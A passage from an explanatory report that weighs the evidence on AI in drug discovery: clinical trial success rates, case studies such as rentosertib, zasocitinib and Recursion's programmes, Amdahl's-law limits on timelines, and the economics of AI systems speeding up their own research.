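Jayatunga and colleagues published that earlier count, the first systematic one, in 2024 as *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* According to Dimensions, they worked for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to drug companies. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The 75 drugs they counted had entered trials since 2015 and included vaccines and repurposed drugs. In the table, the fourth column gives the 95% confidence interval, and the last gives the range of industry averages that different writers use for comparison.

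| Trial phase | Successes | Rate | Plausible range | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 29–40% |

The phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If ordinary drugs succeed 65% of the time, a group of 24 would do at least this well only about one time in 75. The phase II result could be luck, since ten ordinary drugs with a 29% success rate would do at least as well about one time in three.

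Phase I mainly tests safety, often in healthy volunteers, so passing it does not show that a drug treats a disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that success in phase I depends on the molecule, while success in phase II depends on whether the target matters in the disease. On that view, AI has made it easier to design well-behaved molecules but not yet to choose targets.

Companies' choice of projects may also explain part of the phase I advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that much of the data came from the companies' own announcements. Companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure.

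The IQVIA Institute's 2026 analysis is a fairer comparison because it compares AI programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Roland reports that 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than the others. The two groups did about equally well in phase II, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare. The AI group was small because the institute included only programmes whose use of AI it had verified. Industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

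PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable figure for phase II: 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advance, compared with 29% across the industry. It describes the data as limited. Advancing is also a looser standard than success, because a company with few other products may continue developing a drug despite doubtful results.

A higher success rate in phase I could increase the number of approved drugs even without an advantage in phase II. If AI were only getting weaker drugs through phase I, more of them should fail in phase II, and Roland reports that this has not happened. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a forecast by the data company PitchBook that the chance of approval could rise from about 8% to 18%. Assuming that 85% of drugs pass phase I, 40% of those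 pass phase II and 52% of the remaining drugs win approval gives about 18%. If the true phase II rate is still 29%, the chance of approval is about 13%. That would still be a useful gain, but the forecast depends heavily on the 40% phase II rate, which comes from four successes in ten trials.

### How much faster do companies find candidates?

AI companies have stronger evidence that they speed up the steps before trials, although they supply most of it themselves. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. According to Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026), the company took 18 months to go from identifying the drug's target to naming a preclinical candidate, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç, tarihte ilk kez onay öncesi* reports that Insilico tested only 78 molecules in that time.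 An older project might have tested about 1,000. BioSpace reports that the same stage took 12 to 18 months for 22 of Insilico's candidates, instead of two and a half to four years.

Figures from Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, suggest that more than half of this saving comes from working in China rather than from AI. He says in City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026) that the work typically takes about four and a half years. He estimates that doing it in China saves roughly two years, and that AI can cut the remaining two and a half years to as little as nine to 12 months.

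The claims about cost are weaker. IntuitionLabs contrasts Insilico's 18 months with a conventional preclinical programme costing more than $430 million. That figure seems to include spending on failed projects, so it is not a fair comparison for a single successful one.

Speed at this stage does not guarantee a useful drug. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its developers, Exscientia and Sumitomo, said in 2020 that the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months instead of about four and a half years. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that they dropped it after phase I even though it appeared safe. Companies also spend years building their technology before they have anything to test. In the count of 117 drugs, companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to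 their first phase I trial.

### Rentosertib and the search for new targets

Rentosertib is one of the most direct tests of whether AI can find good drug targets. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico Medicine says in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) that it used one AI system to pick the protein TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The trial's lead investigator says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

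The first trial in patients was a 12-week phase IIa study published in 2025. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that it enrolled 71 people at 21 sites in China and that the benefit grew with the dose. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those taking a placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

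The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising but very uncertain. The trial divided its patients among three dosing schedules and a placebo, which left about 18 in each group. If the change in lung capacity varies between patients with a standard deviation of 180 millilitres, the margin of error is

1.96 × 180 × √(2/18) ≈ 118 millilitres

The true benefit could therefore be close to zero or about twice the measured one. Comparing the placebo with only the best of three dosing schedules tends to exaggerate the benefit.

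The first patient in a phase III trial received a dose in September 2026. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should finish at the end of 2029. If half the patients receive the drug and results vary as much between patients as in the earlier trial, the margin of error will be about a third as wide. The trial will take about twice as long as Insilico needed to find the candidate. In a release from Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator says approval will take three to four years under favourable conditions.

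### Zasocitinib and a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much closer to approval, but people disagree about whether AI designed it. IntuitionLabs traces it to work by Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger that began around 2016. They used free energy perturbation, a simulation that gradually turns one molecule into a slightly different one on a computer and calculates how the change affects its binding to a protein. If the new version binds more tightly by an energy Δ*G*, the protein holds it stronger by a factor of

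*e*^(Δ*G*/*RT*)

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. At body temperature, an extra 1.4 kilocalories per mole means binding ten times as strong. Chemists can therefore rank proposed changes before making any of the compounds. But this is a calculation from physics, whereas most modern AI learns patterns from data. Nimbus also used some machine learning, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

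Zasocitinib blocks an enzyme called TYK2. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought it for $4 billion upfront in 2022 and tested it in two phase III trials with 1,801 psoriasis patients (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*). Takeda says about 70% of those who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The company expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

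In another trial, Takeda compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, an existing pill that also blocks the enzyme TYK2. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. This is good evidence that a better molecule can help patients even when the target is not new. It provides little evidence about whether computers can pick new targets, because researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 worked.

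### Recursion and the programmes that failed

The American company Recursion Pharmaceuticals uses an automated form of phenotypic screening. Robots grow human cells in small wells, and researchers alter a gene to imitate a disease. They add compounds, stain the cells and photograph them through a microscope. A neural network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers describing how the cells look. Let *h*, *d* and *t* be the lists for healthy cells, diseased cells and diseased cells treated with a compound. A simple score for the compound is then

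((*t* − *d*) · (*h* − *d*)) / |*h* − *d*|²

The score is 0 if the treated cells still look diseased and 1 if they look healthy again. As in other phenotypic screens, though, a cell that looks healthy in a dish does not show that a patient will recover.

REC-994, one of Recursion's most advanced drugs, was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. In a phase II trial, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. With 20 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes the drug's effect as limited. Recursion dropped it in May 2025, along with drugs for a genetic tumour disorder and a bowel infection.

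Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, a drug for people whose bowels develop hundreds of polyps. IntuitionLabs cites the company's report that the polyps shrank by a median of 43% after 13 weeks and 53% after 25. The drug was still in phase II.

Other companies have had mixed results too. The table draws on IntuitionLabs, Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), and MedCity News (2023).

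| Developer | Disease | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo | Schizophrenia | Failed in phase III in 2023, with a high placebo response |
| BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe in phase IIa, but did not relieve itch or inflammation |
| Verge Genomics | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Failed in an early trial |
| Schrödinger | Cancer | Stopped in phase I after two treatment-related deaths |
| Generate:Biomedicines | Severe asthma | AI-engineered antibody entered phase III in December 2025 |

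Insilico promotes rentosertib as the first generative AI-driven drug to reach phase III. Sumitomo's molecule and the asthma antibody both reached it earlier, so the claim is true only if neither counts as generative AI-driven.

AI can also help tailor a treatment to each patient. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a phase III trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour. Merck has announced that the trial met its goal for recurrence-free survival. That result supports the treatment as a whole but does not show how much the AI's choice of targets contributed.

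### How many results would show a real improvement?

Drug research has changed most in how molecules are found and improved. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) describes a review in which he, Bender, Scannell and others call the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Their model suggests that raising success rates around phase II would help more than an equal improvement elsewhere, but much AI work happens earlier, where data are plentiful. Databases list more than a million compounds that act on a biological target, compared with only thousands of marketed drugs.

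Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage development.

To see how many would be enough, suppose ordinary drugs succeed in phase II at a known rate *p*₀ and AI-designed drugs at a higher rate *p*₁. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers need about

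*n* = (1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

results from AI-designed drugs. The table takes 29% as the ordinary rate.

| True phase II success rate with AI | Results needed |
|---|---|
| 35% | About 460 |
| 40% | About 140 |
| 45% | About 67 |
| 58% | About 20 |

A doubling of the success rate would thus show up quickly, but a smaller rise, though still valuable, could take many years to confirm. Even if all 60 drugs that had completed phase I in the 2026 count also completed phase II, they would be slightly too few to establish a rise to 45%. The number of results needed also depends on the benchmark. AIAIAI.FYI cites an FDA figure of about 33% for drugs that move on from phase II, and against that benchmark researchers would need about 360 results to confirm a rate of 40%.

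Phase III results are even scarcer, as only a few AI-designed drugs have finished that phase. If about half of ordinary drugs succeed in phase III, confirming a rise to 65% for AI-designed drugs would take about 85 results.

A fair study would also compare drugs for similar diseases and separate new targets from established ones. With a comparison group instead of a fixed benchmark, detecting a rise in the success rate from 29% to 40% would take about 300 drugs in each group. Researchers would need to decide which drugs count as AI-designed before the trials begin. Otherwise, people may be more likely to call a drug such as zasocitinib AI-designed because it succeeded.

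## Does AI direction remove the limits of parallel experiments?

Most companies that use AI to find drugs apply it to one or two steps of a project. People who expect AI to transform science envision AI systems that choose the experiments, design what goes into them, interpret the results and eventually run the laboratory. AI has already eased some of the limits on earlier high-throughput work, mainly the dependence on fixed lists of candidates. There is much less evidence that it can ease the limits that mattered most in drug research, by supplying more predictive tests or shortening the wait for results in patients.

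### Choosing experiments and designing candidates

A brute-force screen tests many candidates that earlier results could have ruled out. Algorithms avoid much of this waste. The typical self-driving laboratory needed about a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with, which was usually random choice. This is an advance over a screening robot, but in the few direct comparisons with expert chemists, the algorithms needed only slightly fewer experiments.

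Language models also seem to be getting better at deciding what to do next, at least in software research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on 129 moments when the company's researchers had taken an unproductive turn. Versions of its model Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best version of November 2025 and 64% for the best version of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the scores do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise between versions is better evidence of improvement, although the judge was also Claude.

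AI can also design candidates that no library contains. A screen can only find what is in its library, which may be one reason searches for new antibiotics failed so often. Researchers have made working viruses from AI-written genomes, which is good evidence that AI can get past this limit. In medicine and materials, the benefit has so far appeared mostly in intermediate outputs. AI-designed drugs seem to pass phase I trials more often than other drugs but have no clear advantage in phase II. No company appears to sell a product based on one of DeepMind's predicted crystals.

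### Connecting what scientists already know

Amodei believes that hundreds of major biological discoveries could be made by connecting enough of what biologists already know. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The limit here is how much one person can read and remember, and language models clearly exceed it. But Google's AI co-scientist reached an explanation that a London team had already worked out, and a Danish group says it had found Anthropic's enzyme system years earlier. These cases suggest that AI can quickly catch up with specialists, but they are weaker evidence that it can find what specialists have missed.

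Published biology may also be a poor guide for AI. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell suggested that most of the biomedical literature may be false, irrelevant or both. AI systems that learn from patterns need data that closely resemble the problem, and researchers lack such data for many poorly treated diseases. He concluded that AI would be "incrementally helpful but not revolutionary" in drug discovery. He wrote that before the recent language models, but in a later interview with Lubroth he still said that feeding AI data from poor biological models "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

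### Could AI build better tests?

In medicine, a better test would probably help more than any other improvement. In Scannell and Bosley's model, raising a test's predictive validity from 0.4 to 0.5 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. Scannell and colleagues count AI among the tools for scoring candidates, so an AI model also has a predictive validity. If that validity is low, running the model faster helps no more than speeding up a poor screen.

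Amodei expects AI to raise validity, for example by finding ways to learn from cells what now requires live animals. More generally, he accepts that intelligence is of little use when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. But he thinks AI would gradually find ways around most shortages.

There is little evidence yet that AI direction removes these limits, partly because the problem is circular. To train a program to predict how patients will respond to drugs, researchers need many examples of how patients did respond. If their current tests rarely pick out good drugs, they will have few examples of success. Scannell told Lubroth that computing in biology is often limited more by data than by algorithms, and that collecting new data is often slow. He thinks the company Axiom is doing promising work on predicting toxicity.

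Another possibility is to combine tests that are individually poor. If *k* tests each have a validity of *ρ* and their errors are independent, the average of their scores has a validity of

*ρ* / √(*ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*²)/*k*)

Averaging four tests that each have a validity of 0.3 would give a validity of 0.53 if their errors were independent, which Scannell jokingly calls "uncorrelated wrongness". If all four were wrong for the same reason, the average would be no better than a single test. Scannell co-founded Etheros, a company working on neurodegenerative disease, after seeing positive results from 12 studies of its compounds in macaques, rats, mice and pigs with very different kinds of nerve damage. An AI system that can read thousands of studies might find more such combinations of tests. But researchers would still have to judge whether the errors were independent, and Etheros is too young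 for its approach to have produced an approved drug.

### Automating every step

Screening robots sped up one step of a project and left the others as slow as before. Amodei's virtual biologist would do or direct every step. Laboratories are far from this, since people still did some of the physical work in both the A-Lab and GPT-5's protein experiments.

Even full automation would leave the physical waiting times. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole project. Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010) that a typical drug takes 13.5 years from the start of the search for a hit to launch. Finding a hit takes 1 year, turning it into a lead 1.5, improving the lead 2 and preclinical testing 1, for a total of 5.5 years. The remaining 8 years go on phase I (1.5), phase II (2.5), phase III (2.5) and approval (1.5). If AI made the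 first 5.5 years of work 100 times faster, the speed-up would be

13.5 / (8 + 5.5/100) ≈ 1.7

The table compares this with other changes.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Work before trials goes 100 times faster | 8.1 years | 1.7 times |
| Trials and approval take half as long | 9.5 years | 1.4 times |
| Both | 4.1 years | 3.3 times |
| Work before trials goes 100 times faster, and trials and approval take 1 year | 1.1 years | 12.8 times |

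The last row is close to what Amodei thinks is possible for drugs that work very well. His forecast of roughly tenfold faster progress in biology can therefore hold for drug development only if trials also become much shorter.

Amdahl's law limits how soon a given drug can arrive, but not how many can be in development at once. If AI supplied ten times as many equally good candidates and companies put them all into trials, approvals would eventually rise tenfold, even if no single drug arrived sooner. The trials would need about ten times as many patients and ten times as much money. Running trials in parallel does not help when researchers must learn from one drug before designing the next. In ten years, they could complete only one such cycle if each took eight years, but nine if each took just over a year.

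### Proof in people

Amodei is right that a drug with a large benefit needs a smaller trial to prove it, but a large benefit does not make rare side effects easier to find. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with *n* patients has a chance of

1 − 0.999^*n*

of including at least one such case. To make that chance 95%, researchers need about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. If the harm takes five years to appear, they also need five years. Patients who are dying of an untreatable disease may reasonably accept the uncertainty, but healthy people taking a pill to prevent a disease have less reason to.

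Anthropic accepts part of this argument. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company says that even a self-improving AI could not find out early what a drug does over decades of use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, extend the argument from biology to institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change how they work and learn what they can trust. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that scientists publish vastly more papers than before without a matching rise in progress. If the bottleneck in science is something other than producing results, they argue, using AI to produce more of them is like widening a road that leads to a crowded toll booth. Drug screening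 followed a similar pattern, although the number of papers is an even cruder measure of progress than the number of hits.

Scannell makes a similar distinction between problems that engineers can solve with enough money, such as reaching the Moon, and problems that also require changes in markets, regulation and working habits. He puts AI in drug research in the second group and calls the wilder forecasts for drug research "preposterous". He compares it to the electrification of American factories, an analogy he credits to David Shaywitz. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old belts and shafts, and productivity barely rose. The large gains came over the next 20 to 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories so that each workstation had its own power. By this analogy, AI could still bring large gains even if today's are small, but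 they could take decades rather than Amodei's five to ten years.

Amodei replies that AI could help with the rebuilding too, for example by improving the trial system. How quickly it could do so depends partly on how fast regulators and the public are willing to change the rules, and the history of laboratory automation offers little evidence about that.

### How much do more researchers help?

Forecasts of rapid progress also depend on how well many researchers can divide the work, which the exponent *λ* represents in Forethought's equation. At Forethought's value of 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make research about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). If *λ* is 0.5, research is only ten times as fast.

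Economists do not know this exponent well. In Forethought's equation, when the number of researchers grows steadily, technology grows at *λ*/*β* times the same rate, where *β* reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists can therefore estimate only the ratio from a period of steady growth. Forethought's values of 0.75 and 2.4 give a ratio of 0.31, but so do 0.5 and 1.6. Both pairs would fit the same past, but their predictions for a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers differ by a factor of three. To tell which pair is right, economists would need cases in which the number of researchers jumped while little else changed, and such cases are rare.

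Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, face the same difficulty in AI research. They estimate the ratio at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year, but they give no separate value for *λ*. An exponent measured on people might not apply to AI agents, which can share results almost instantly. That should reduce duplication, but copies of the same model may tend to have the same ideas.

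### Software as a test case

Researchers would learn most from a study that followed the use of AI from the laboratory to finished products. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers seemed to be such a study. He reported that scientists at a materials company who used an AI tool filed more patents and developed more new products. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology later disavowed the paper, so its figures are not evidence for either side.

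Software offers better evidence because developers can test most programs in minutes or hours, without cells or patients. If AI can remove the old limits anywhere, it should do so here first. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to the company, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which means it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. It does not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that laboratories have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

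How much Anthropic has gained depends on what is measured. *When AI builds itself* gives figures for code and for researchers' output. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), the document Anthropic published with that model, covers the company's overall pace of progress. The last two rows of the table come from a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

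| Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times as much |
| Output as Anthropic's research staff estimate it, March 2026 | 4 times as much |
| Anthropic's pace of progress, September 2026 | No sustained doubling |
| Coding activity in the wider study | Up by as much as 180% |
| Software releases in the wider study | Up 30% |

The gains are smaller on measures closer to the purpose of the work. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The fourfold figure is the median answer of 130 employees, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In the wider study, downloads did not rise as much as releases did.

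Amdahl's law could account for much of the gap between the increases in coding and releases. Suppose developers write code 2.8 times as fast and do everything else at the old pace. Releases would then rise 30% if coding had taken a little over a third of their time. This is only a rough check, because the factor of 2.8 comes from the largest increase in the study, 180%, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work.

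People still have to review code, and The Decoder reports that this review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Computing power is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its models. If a company adds agents without buying more computing power, each agent gets a smaller share.

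Predictive validity is also a problem in software research, where a small experiment may not predict the results that matter. When Anthropic asks Claude to speed up a small training program, the test measures exactly what the company wants. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. In another experiment, agents looked for ways in which a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, for about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses.

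### Can faster AI research feed on itself?

AI systems can help build their successors, which screening robots did not do. This may be the clearest difference between AI and earlier automation. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automated AI research could set off an accelerating cycle of software improvements without additional chips.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for such a cycle to sustain itself:

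return to research × *r* × response of capability > 1

They use their ratio of about 1 as the return to research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The response of capability is about 6.5 points on this index each time software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The remaining term, *r*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of capability. The product exceeds 1 only if *r* is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

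They estimate that the actual value of *r* is about 9%. The index rose 16 points between a Claude model of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and they take the staff estimate of a fourfold gain in output as the effect on research. A gain of 15% per point would have multiplied output about ninefold over the same period. They think even fourfold is very likely too high, so the true *r* may be below 9%, but they also think *r* is rising. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

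A cycle that cannot sustain itself can still speed up research. With *r* at 9%, the product is about 0.6, so in a simple version of the model each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total, including the original improvement, is about two and a half times the original. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold and adds that a system can pass it before anyone sees progress accelerate, so slow progress today doesn't prove that the threshold is far away.

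Even a self-sustaining cycle might not reach medicine quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI systems improve AI software from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because computers can check such work quickly and automatically. They expect faster progress in programming, games, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, while fields with messier problems could lag.
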